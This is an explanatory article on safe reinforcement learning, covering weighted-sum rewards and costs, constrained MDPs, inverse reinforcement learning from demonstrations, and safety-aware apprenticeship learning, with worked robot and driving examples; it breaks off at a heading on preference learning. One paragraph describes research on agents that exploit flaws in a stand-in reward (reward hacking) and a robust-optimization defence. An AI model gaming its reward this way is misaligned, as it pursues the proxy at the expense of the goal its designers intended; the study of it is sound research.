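# Writing reward and cost as weighted sums of features in safe reinforcement learning

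## How reward and cost become weighted sums of features

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep certain harms or expenses, called costs, within limits. Someone has to define both reward and cost. A common way is to choose a few measurable quantities, called features, such as speed or distance to the nearest person, multiply each by a weight, and add the results. This sum is called a dot product.

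### The decision problem and its limits

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state s, which describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent also receives a reward r(s,a), a single number. For a delivery robot in an office building, the state might include the robot's position, its battery charge and the places where people are standing, and the actions might be moves in four directions.

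A policy π is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Each run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Most trajectories depend partly on chance, so the agent usually aims to maximize the expected return, J(π).

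An ordinary MDP has no place for a limit. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, supplies one. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. Next to its reward the agent now receives one or more cost signals c(s,a), and each cost has a threshold d. A cost signal might be 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, or it might measure damage. The task becomes:

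maximize J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d for every cost,

where C(π) is the expected discounted total of that cost under the policy.

The limit applies to an average over runs, so a policy can exceed it on one run and still satisfy the constraint if other runs stay far enough below it. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. One example is the torque limit on a robot arm, since exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. Limits on expected totals are more common in research, and they are the kind that fits naturally with weighted sums.

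### From features to one short vector

A feature vector φ(s,a) is a fixed list of k numbers measured from a state and an action. A weight vector w has one number per feature, which sets how much that feature adds to the reward or takes from it:

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a).

A cost takes the same form with its own weights, c(s,a) = v·φ(s,a). Reward and cost can share one list of features, because a weight of zero removes a feature from either sum.

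This choice has a large consequence for whole policies, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Start with the return of one trajectory τ and put the weighted sum in place of the reward:

Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(sₜ,aₜ).

The weights stay the same from step to step, so each wᵢ can move out in front of the sum over time:

Σᵢ wᵢ [ Σₜ γᵗ φᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) ].

The bracket holds the discounted total of feature i along the trajectory. The list of all k such totals is the trajectory's feature totals, Φ(τ), and the return is therefore w·Φ(τ). Now average over the trajectories that the policy might produce. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

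J(π) = E[w·Φ(τ)] = w·E[Φ(τ)] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the average total of each feature under that policy. The same steps with the cost weights v give C(π) = v·μ(π), so the safety constraint becomes v·μ(π) ≤ d.

A policy for a large building specifies an action for every combination of position, charge and bystanders, but once the features are fixed, its expected reward and cost depend only on k numbers, its feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return under any weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this fact to judge whether an imitator does as well as the person it imitates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two policies' feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, their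 returns differ by at most ε under any weight vector of length at most 1. This includes the true weight vector, even though nobody has written it down.

Estimating μ(π) does not require a model of the environment. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) run the policy several times, compute the feature totals for each run and take the mean. This estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise with more runs.

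Summarizing a policy by μ also loses information. Anything φ leaves out is missing from μ, and no choice of weights can recover it. Because μ holds averages, it also can't distinguish a policy that passes close to three people on every run from one that passes close to thirty on every tenth run and nobody on the others.

### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose the delivery robot has three features: progress towards its deliveries, energy used, and a feature that equals 1 at any step spent near a person and 0 otherwise. Route A goes through the lobby. Route B takes a service corridor, which is slower but empty. Without discounting or chance, a route's feature expectations are the plain sums of its features over all steps. These totals are (10, 4, 3) for route A and (8, 3, 0) for route B.

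With weights w = (1, −0.5, −2), route A scores 10 − 2 − 6 = 2 and route B scores 8 − 1.5 − 0 = 6.5, so the robot takes route B, through the corridor. If the designer changes the third weight to −0.1, route A's score rises to 7.7 and route B's stays at 6.5, so the robot takes route A, through the lobby.

| | Progress | Energy | Steps near a person | Score with third weight −2 | Score with third weight −0.1 |
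|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7.7 |
| Route B | 8 | 3 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Without the penalty for steps near a person, route A leads by 8 to 6.5. Route A has three such steps, so a weight of −0.5 on each one cancels its lead of 1.5. At −0.6 the robot avoids the lobby, and at −0.4 it drives through. The designer can't tell from these weights alone that the ranking changes between them.

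The threshold also changes when other weights change. Suppose the company has a busy month and doubles the weight on progress to 2. Before the people count is included, route A now scores 18 and route B scores 14.5, so the penalty per step has to exceed about 1.17 to keep the robot out of the lobby. A penalty of 1 was more than enough before but is now too low, even though the weight on safety hasn't changed.

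A designer can instead treat steps near a person as a cost, with cost weights v = (0, 0, 1) and threshold d = 1. Route A has a cost of 3, so it fails whatever the reward weights are, even in the busy month. A large enough penalty would still give the same choice here, but in some problems no fixed penalty can replace the threshold.

The constraint limits the expected cost, so a single run can exceed the limit. A robot that picks route A at random one time in three, and route B otherwise, averages exactly one step near a person per run and satisfies the constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomize, since a mix of behaviours can meet a limit exactly when a single fixed behaviour would go over or under it. A limit on average cost therefore can't express the requirement that the robot never pass more than one person.

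A policy's feature expectations place it at a point in a space with one axis per feature. The weight vector w gives a direction in this space, and the best policy is the one that lies farthest in that direction. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) formally states that finding the best policy for w means maximizing a linear function over the set of feature expectations that policies can reach, and that the best policy always lies on the boundary of this set. Changing the weights changes the direction, while a cost constraint cuts off part of the set along a hyperplane.

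### What "linear" does and does not claim

A reward that is linear in its features can still be nonlinear in the state. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the linear form does not limit expressiveness, because φ can be a nonlinear function. For example, a weight on distance to a person would make the step from ten metres to eleven as valuable as the step from zero to one, although the extra metre matters far more close to the person. A feature that equals 1 within one metre and 0 beyond, or one that fades smoothly with distance, avoids this problem, and the reward is still a weighted sum.

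In a weighted sum, features trade off at constant rates and do not interact. Suppose going fast and being near a person are each fine alone, but going fast near a person is bad. If the robot has one feature for "fast" and another for "near", the first two conditions force both weights to zero, so the combination also scores zero. No weights on these two features can express the rule. The designer has to anticipate the interaction and add a third feature, the product of the two, which equals 1 only when the robot is both fast and near.

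Return also adds up over steps, so without discounting, three steps near a person count three times as much as one. A designer who thinks the tenth intrusion on the same person is worse than the first needs a state that includes the number of intrusions so far and a feature that uses that number.

With enough features every reward is linear, and there are cheap ways to get there. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call the linear form "not restrictive" for the simple reason that one of the features could be the reward itself. A less trivial route uses the occupancy measure. For a policy π, the occupancy measure x(s,a) is the expected number of times, with discounting, that the policy takes action a in state s. When states and actions are finite in number, expected return is

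J(π) = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a),

with the sum running over all pairs of state and action. This is already a dot product. The matching features are a list with one entry for every pair, equal to 1 for the pair that is happening now and 0 everywhere else. The weights are then simply the table of rewards, and the feature expectations are the occupancy measure. Lindner and colleagues rely on this when they remark that, in the finite case, assuming linear costs involves no loss of generality.

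The occupancy measure is useful in its own right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts Altman's result that a CMDP becomes a linear program, a type of optimization problem for which fast and reliable methods exist, once the unknown is x and no longer the policy. The objective is linear in x, each cost limit is linear in x, and the remaining conditions only make sure that the visits are consistent with one another:

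Σₐ x(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′) for every state s.

Here ρ(s) is the chance of starting in s, P(s | s′,a′) is the chance of moving there from s′ after action a′, and the second sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). In words, visits to a state equal starts in it plus discounted arrivals. Solving the program gives the best x, and *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) describes how to turn that x back into a policy that chooses each action in a state with probability equal to the action's share of that state's total x.

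Kushwaha and colleagues multiply x by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to one, while Lindner and colleagues do not. With this factor, the sum of x times r equals 1 − γ times the discounted return, and cost thresholds need to be multiplied by 1 − γ too. If γ = 0.99, an uncorrected threshold is 100 times too large.

So any finite problem has a linear reward, but it may need a very long list of weights. An office with 10,000 floor positions and four moves has 40,000 state-action pairs, and so 40,000 weights, even if the state records only the robot's position. Barreto and colleagues also consider a version with one feature per transition, from a state through an action to the next state, which would require 400 million weights for the same office. No designer can fill in such a table by hand, and nobody can tell what the robot is optimizing for by looking at one. In practice, the reward is restricted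 mainly by the decision to use a few features that people can name. The short vector μ(π) is the sum of x(s,a) φ(s,a) over all pairs, where x is the occupancy measure, so the features determine how much information about x the vector keeps.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue for restricting rewards to weighted sums of features. They study agents that exploit flaws in a stand-in reward, and they train policies against the worst reward still consistent with the stand-in. If that reward can be any function, it may be implausible and impossible to interpret. If it must be a weighted sum of known features, such as vehicle speed, acceleration and the gap to the car in front, a person can inspect the weights and see where the policy is vulnerable. However, when they scored the policies on rewards containing features absent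 from training, performance dropped noticeably only for those trained with this restriction. The value of a short feature list therefore depends on how well it covers the features that matter.

### Scale and units

Multiplying every reward weight by the same positive number does not change any ranking. With w = (10, −5, −20), the delivery robot's routes score 20 and 65 instead of 2 and 6.5, and route B still ranks first. Multiplying by a negative number would reverse the order. We can scale the cost weights in the same way if we also scale the threshold. For example, doubling both the cost weights v and the threshold d leaves the same policies safe.

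Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged when all policies run for the same length of time or forever, because each return rises by the same amount. Liu and colleagues use both facts to fix the mean and spread of the unknown reward at convenient values. When runs can end early, however, adding a constant can change which policy is best. For example, a bonus of 1 per step would reward the delivery robot for taking longer.

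The size of an individual weight depends on the units of its feature. Suppose the energy figures above are in tens of watt-hours. In watt-hours, the totals become 40 and 30, and the weight has to change from −0.5 to −0.05 to keep the scores the same. The weight is now ten times smaller, although the robot's priorities haven't changed. The pandemic simulator that Liu and colleagues use has a stand-in reward with weights of 10 on infections, 0.1 on keeping restrictions at a lower stage and 0.01 on changing them smoothly. How much infections matter relative to smoothness also depends on how much each feature varies between plausible policies, so the weights alone don't show that infections matter a thousand times as much.

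One response is to put the features on a common scale before comparing their weights. Liu and colleagues go further and "whiten" the features, recombining them so that, under a reference policy, each new feature has a mean square of one and the product of any two averages zero. This simplifies the algebra considerably. But each new feature is generally a mixture of the old ones, so the new weights must be converted back before they can be interpreted as weights on speed or infections.

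### Storing feature expectations and changing the weights

Changing the weights does not change a fixed policy's feature expectations μ(π). Since J(π) = w·μ(π), a designer who has stored μ(π) can compute the policy's return under new weights with one dot product, without running the policy again. The table for the delivery robot uses this calculation to show the effect of changing the third weight from −2 to −0.1.

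Barreto and colleagues build on this separation with successor features, ψ(s,a), which are a policy's feature expectations from a given state and first action onwards. The value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy is ψ(s,a)·w. Successor features follow the same kind of recursion as ordinary values. They equal the features collected now plus γ times the expected successor features of the next step. Standard reinforcement learning methods can therefore learn ψ without modification by treating each feature as a reward. For a finite problem whose features depend only on the state, *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) gives all the successor features at once as (I − γP)⁻¹Φ, where I is the identity matrix, P holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and the matrix Φ has one row of features per state.

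This is useful when the environment is stable but priorities change. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods vary, so each new price list is a new w. They also describe an animal that values water and food differently depending on whether it is thirsty or hungry.

Re-scoring, however, only evaluates existing policies and does not find the best policy for the new weights. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route, C, with totals (9, 6, 0). Under the original weights C scores 6, less than route B, so the robot may never have learned it. If energy then becomes free and its weight drops to zero, C scores 9, while B scores 8 and A scores 4. A designer who had stored only A and B would pick B without knowing that C was better.

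Barreto and colleagues offer a partial remedy called generalized policy improvement. The agent evaluates each available action under every stored policy, using the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state, provided the stored values are exact. If the values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε for γ = 0.99. The resulting policy can outperform every stored policy by switching between them, but it isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

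*Successor Feature Representations* (2021) stresses that the stored quantities approximate the true values well only if the reward is a weighted sum of the stored features. If the building's manager later decides that the robot must also keep quiet, and noise was never a feature, the stored vectors don't help, and someone has to run the policies again and measure the noise.

The arithmetic so far also requires a known w. For a task such as driving, it is hard to write down how the aims should trade off, so in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng start from an expert's demonstrations and assume the expert maximizes a weighted sum of known features.

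## Learning weights from demonstrations in simulated highway driving

Abbeel and Ng built on earlier work in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set is always large, so they also needed a rule for choosing one reward from it.

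### Ng and Russell's linear programs

Take a problem with finitely many states, and number the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, and let P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities for action 1 and for some other action a. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives Ng and Russell's condition for the expert's policy to be optimal:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

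The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the expert's policy, so the condition means that, from every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under action 1 as under any other action. Each row is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. A problem with 100 states and five actions therefore gives 400 linear inequalities, and a linear program can search the rewards that satisfy them.

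R = 0 satisfies every condition for the expert's policy to be optimal, because all policies are equally good when nothing earns any reward. A blog post on the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one doesn't fix this, because it rules out R = 0 but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

Ng and Russell chose the reward that makes the expert's action beat the next best action by the widest margin, summed over states. They capped the size of the rewards because doubling them would otherwise always double the margin. They also subtracted a penalty on the rewards' absolute sizes, which pushes most of them to zero. These heuristics favor a simple and decisive reward, but they don't guarantee that it is the one the expert had in mind.

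For a large or continuous state space, nobody can list a reward for every state, so Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features. Values are then linear in the weights, which are the only unknowns, so the inequalities stay linear and the problem stays easy to solve. Course slides from Brown University (2024) list the other changes: checking the inequalities only at sampled states, bounding the weights, and penalizing violations rather than forbidding them, in case no weights on these features make the expert optimal.

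Their last algorithm needs only recorded trajectories. It searches for weights under which the expert scores higher than a set of other policies. It then trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the set and repeats. The Brown slides describe the algorithm as impractical but an important first step.

### From finding the reward to matching the expert

Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but changed the goal to finding a policy that does as well as the expert under the expert's reward, even if no one ever finds that reward. Their motivating case was highway driving, where replaying a driver's movements wouldn't work because the traffic is different every time.

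The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the feature totals of the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations too.
2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the expert leads every policy found so far by the largest margin t. That is, maximize over w the smallest value of w·(μ_E − μ(πⱼ)).
3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
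4. Otherwise, train a new policy on the reward w·φ, compute its feature expectations, add it to the set and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses to separate two groups of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes w as a classifier that separates the expert from the imitators so far, while step 4 searches for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert.

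When the loop stops, at least one policy in the set comes within ε of the expert's return under the true weights, but the algorithm can't determine which one. A person can inspect the policies and choose one, or the designer can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of μ_E.

Closeness in feature expectations limits the gap in return, and the proof takes one line. For any weight vector w of length at most 1,

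|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine never exceeds 1. The left-hand side is the difference in return between imitator and expert, and the bound holds for all the weights, including the unknown true ones.

The condition cannot be weakened, because if the feature expectations differ by more than ε, the weight vector of length 1 along their difference gives returns that also differ by more than ε.

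The guarantee is relative to the expert, who may be a poor driver, and it depends on the features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward includes something φ leaves out, the loss grows in proportion to the largest error the weighted sum makes in any state.

### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

With k features, each between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after at most on the order of

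k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

rounds. To reach tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

expert trajectories. Neither formula contains the number of states, so a short feature list keeps the amount of teaching manageable in a very large problem.

The sample bound is still far higher than the number of trajectories needed in practice. With 15 features, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ε = 5, where the largest possible return is 100, it requires about 77,000 trajectories. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions with one feature each, where moves failed 30% of the time. A few demonstrations brought the learned policy close to the expert's performance. Three simpler imitation methods needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. One of them repeated whatever the expert had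 done in the same cell and moved at random in cells the expert had not visited.

In a small example of these rounds, a car drives for four time steps on a three-lane road, without discounting. One feature counts steps in the right lane, the other counts steps in the middle lane, and the left lane has no feature. The teacher averages three steps in the right lane and one in the middle, so μ_E = (3, 1).

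The starting policy stays in the left lane, at (0, 0). The direction that best separates it from the teacher is (3, 1), and the best policy for those weights always drives in the right lane, at (4, 0). The mix of these two policies closest to the teacher is at (3, 0), which leaves a gap of (0, 1). The next weight vector therefore rewards only the middle lane and produces a policy at (0, 4). The teacher lies on the line between (4, 0) and (0, 4), so choosing the right-lane policy three times in four and the middle-lane policy otherwise matches the teacher exactly.

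In each round, a feature's weight is proportional to the remaining difference on that feature between the teacher and the best mix of policies so far. In the last round, the right lane had a weight of zero, even though the teacher spent most of the time there, because the mix already matched the teacher on that feature. The weights from this procedure are therefore a poor measure of what the teacher values.

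Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler projection method, which keeps one mix of policies and moves it in a straight line towards each new policy. In the example, the mix moves from (3, 0) to (2.52, 0.64), which is 0.6 from the teacher. The next round only reduces the distance to 0.52. The left-lane policy no longer helps by then, but it still makes up 17% of the mix, and its share shrinks slowly.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognized this as the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimization algorithm from 1956. The feature expectations that policies and their mixes can reach form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the task is to find its closest point to μ_E. Computing that point directly is infeasible, since even 100 states and five actions allow about 10⁷⁰ deterministic policies. Frank–Wolfe instead repeatedly finds the point of the polytope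 farthest in the direction of steepest improvement and moves part of the way there. For squared distance, that direction is μ_E minus the current mix's feature expectations, so finding the farthest point means solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with that difference as the reward weights.

This reading let Zahavy and colleagues use decades of convergence results to remove the logarithm from the 2004 bound on rounds. They also added "away steps", which take probability from policies that no longer help, such as the left-lane policy above. With away steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), so halving the tolerance ε adds a fixed number of rounds, whereas under the 2004 bound it at least quadruples the number. The constants still depend on the number of features and the discount factor.

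### Five driving styles

In the 2004 paper's highway simulator, the car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, on a road with three lanes. Its five actions were steering to one of the three lanes and driving on the left or right verge. Because the car could not brake, the driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five features recorded which lane or verge the car was in, and ten recorded the distance in car lengths to the nearest car in the same lane, with zero meaning a collision.

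One of the authors demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, or 1,200 time steps. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred the right lane. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. Two others favoured the right-hand side of the road. One left the right lane to avoid cars, and the other returned to it from the verge to hit them. The last drove in the middle lane and ignored other traffic. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds and the authors chose a policy by inspection.

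| Style | Time in collision, teacher | Time in collision, learned policy | Time in right lane, teacher | Time in right lane, learned policy | Weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0% | 0.01% | 59.8% | 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% | +0.108 |
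| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.009 |

The method copied the dangerous styles about as faithfully as the careful ones. The copy of the nasty driver was the least accurate in matching the demonstrator's lane choices, but it spent even more time in collisions than the demonstrator did. Faithful copying of dangerous driving is consistent with the guarantee, which defines success by the demonstrator's own reward and not by a separate standard of good driving.

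The weights mostly make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. Collisions have a negative weight for both careful drivers, a positive weight for the two who aimed at other cars, and a weight near zero for the driver who ignored traffic. But the nice driver supposedly disliked both verges, yet the learned weight is −0.044 for the left verge and only −0.004 for the right. In the demonstration, this driver was on the right verge 6.6% of the time and never on the left. Someone who read the weights as the driver's values would conclude that the driver barely minded the right verge.

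The evidence is also thin by later standards. Each style had only one demonstration, nobody had specified a true reward to score the policies against, and the authors judged partly by eye how closely the policies resembled the demonstrations.

### Maximum entropy and the choice among explanations

Matching feature expectations leaves two ambiguities. Many weight vectors can make the same behaviour optimal, and many behaviours can have the same feature expectations. In the four-step example, a car matches the teacher if it picks one lane for the whole trip, choosing the right lane with probability 3/4 and the middle lane otherwise. A car that picks its lane again at every step with the same probabilities also matches the teacher, if it can change lanes freely.

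*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's feature totals on average. This distribution spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. In the example, it corresponds to the car that picks a lane at random at every step, because that car's probability is spread over more possible trips.

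The form of the distribution follows from a short calculation. The task is to maximize the entropy −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) over trajectories τ, subject to Σ P(τ)Φ(τ) = μ_E and probabilities that add up to 1. Each condition gets a Lagrange multiplier, a price that folds it into the quantity being maximized. With w for the prices on the features and c for the price on the total probability, setting the derivative to zero gives

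−log P(τ) − 1 + w·Φ(τ) + c = 0, and so P(τ) = exp(w·Φ(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·Φ(τ)) over all trajectories. The prices play the part of reward weights. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one with a reward higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. The expert no longer has to be perfect, because the model treats a slightly worse route as somewhat less probable and not as impossible.

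To find w, Ziebart and colleagues maximize the probability of the demonstrations. The average log-probability per demonstration is w·μ_E − log Z(w), and its gradient is

μ_E − Σ P(τ)Φ(τ),

the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. If the teacher spends more time in the right lane than the model predicts, the weight on the right lane goes up. At the maximum the difference is zero, so the feature expectations match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies again. In an environment without randomness, the objective has no false peaks to get stuck on.

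The gradient can be computed without listing all trajectories. A backward pass through the states works like the usual value calculation, but sums exponentiated rewards over the actions instead of taking the best action. This gives a probability for each action. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to calculate the model's expected visits to each state, and multiplying the visits by the features gives the model's feature expectations. For environments with random transitions, the 2008 paper assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Later versions based on causal entropy don't need this assumption.

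Zero weights now make all trajectories equally likely, so they no longer fit every expert, only one who chooses trajectories uniformly at random. The scale of the weights also matters. Doubling them leaves the best trajectory unchanged but makes the modeled driver follow it more consistently.

Some ambiguity remains in the weights. In the highway simulator, the car is always in exactly one of five positions, so adding the same number to all five position weights changes the reward of every trajectory of a given length by the same amount and leaves their probabilities unchanged. More generally, even complete knowledge of a policy doesn't determine the reward. Observing optimal behaviour under two different discount rates, or in environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways, can determine it up to a constant.

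Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network with over 300,000 road segments as states and used 22 features to describe road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. For trips not used in training, the model predicted a route from the start and destination. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier margin-based IRL method. The gains were statistically significant but modest. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers weigh safety along with time and fuel, but none of the features measured crashes or near misses, so the weights could reflect safety only through the choice of roads.

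Later researchers kept the probabilistic model but often dropped the weighted sum. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) trains a neural network as the cost function, which removes most of the work of designing features. It estimates the sum over trajectories from samples, and was applied to simulated tasks and real robot arms. Linear rewards remain useful where people already have meaningful features, as in route planning, and feature expectations remain a standard way to compare an imitator with an expert. Researchers now use the 2004 algorithm mainly as a reference point for newer methods and their proofs.

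### When matching averages is unsafe

The feature-matching guarantee is about average totals, so an imitator can satisfy it and still badly violate a safety requirement. Such requirements often limit the chance that something bad happens at all, as in "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps must be below 5%".

Suppose one feature equals 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a visit to an unsafe state within 64 steps adds at least 0.53 to that feature's discounted total. If the total is the only evidence, its average over runs must stay below about 0.026 to guarantee that the chance of such a visit is below 5%. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) used the same discount factor with a tolerance of ε = 10, about 380 times as large. Under that tolerance, a policy that enters an unsafe state once on every run can still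 count as a close match to an expert who never does. If no feature marks the unsafe states, even an exact match gives little information about how often the policy enters them.

Mixing policies can also produce unsafe individual runs even when the average looks safe. The mix draws one policy for each whole run, and some of its policies may have trained with no weight on safety because the mix had already matched the expert in that respect.

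Zhou and Li demonstrated the problem on an eight-by-eight grid. An agent had to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right while avoiding unsafe cells, and it moved at random in 20% of steps. Four features measured closeness to the two best and two worst cells. The expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, yet all 10,000 demonstrations reached the goal without entering one. The demonstrations must therefore have been selected to include only successful runs. Zhou and Li argue that human teachers do much the same when they show only how a task works.

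Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, trained on these demonstrations, produced a policy with an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell. The learned reward was high at the goal but did not distinguish unsafe cells from ordinary ones. Although every demonstration was safe, the learned policy was more than three times as dangerous as the expert. IRL can provably return unsafe policies when the expert also obeys a constraint that the reward leaves out.

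Zhou and Li's remedy adds a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model of the system. The user specifies which states are unsafe and the highest acceptable probability p* of reaching one. Whenever the learner proposes a policy, the checker calculates the policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state. A policy within the limit joins a set of safe candidates. If a policy exceeds the limit, another program generates a counterexample, a set of trajectories into unsafe states whose probabilities add up to more than p*.

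The counterexamples have feature expectations of their own, so the learner can use them as demonstrations of what to avoid. It chooses weights that maximize

k · w·(μ_E − μ_safe) + (1 − k) · w·(μ_safe′ − μ_bad),

where the first term separates the expert from the nearest safe candidate, and the second separates safe candidates from counterexamples. (Here k is a number between 0 and 1, not the number of features.) At k = 1 this is Abbeel and Ng's original step. After each unsafe policy the algorithm lowers k, which puts more emphasis on avoiding the counterexamples, and after each safe one it returns k to 1. It stops when a safe policy matches the expert within ε or when k has no room left to fall, and in the second case it returns the safe candidate closest to the expert.

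The search starts from a policy known to be safe, such as staying in the first cell, and only returns a policy that has passed the check. The returned policy therefore always meets the limit in the model and is at least as close to the expert as the starting policy. In the worst case, the search returns the starting policy, which may be useless.

On the grid, a limit of 20% gave a policy with a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell, and a limit of 5% gave one with a 4.2% chance. Both policies were safer than the expert. Zhou and Li then turned to cart-pole, a standard test in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. They counted a state as unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was more than 0.3 units off centre on the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations lasted the full 200 steps without a violation.

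| Method | Chance of an unsafe state | Average steps upright |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 49.1% | 165 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit of 25% | 9.3% | 136 |
| Limit of 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| Limit of 15% | 6.9% | 118 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall before the cart can get far from the centre. Between the extremes, the limits reduce danger sharply and performance moderately, but the search doesn't always find the best policy a limit allows. The policy found under the 10% limit is safer than the one found under the 30% limit and keeps the pole up for longer. It also satisfies the 30% limit, so the search under that limit missed a better policy.

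In the third test, mountain-car, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach a hilltop within 66 steps. Zhou and Li added speed limits near both edges. With the original algorithm, the car broke these limits with a probability of 69.2% and took 54 steps on average, compared with 40 for the expert. Capping the probability of speeding at 50% reduced it to 47.2% and added only one step, while a cap of 30% reduced it to 18.9% but raised the average to 64 steps. With a cap of 20%, the car never reached the top in time.

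For cart-pole and mountain-car, Zhou and Li built the model from sampled data because the learner did not know the exact dynamics. The checker's percentages apply to that model, so a policy's real risk can be higher where the model is wrong. The method also needs someone to identify the unsafe states in advance, since 2,000 flawless demonstrations included none.

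## Learning weights from comparisons with a robot arm in a kitchen

Demonstrations only help if someone can perform the task, and steering a seven-joint robot arm past a hot stove is difficult. Few people could say how much reward a movement deserves, but choosing between two movements is easier. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked people to compare pairs of trajectories and learned a reward from their choices. Comparisons suit the weighted sum because each answer puts one linear condition on the weights.

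### What an answer reveals about the weights

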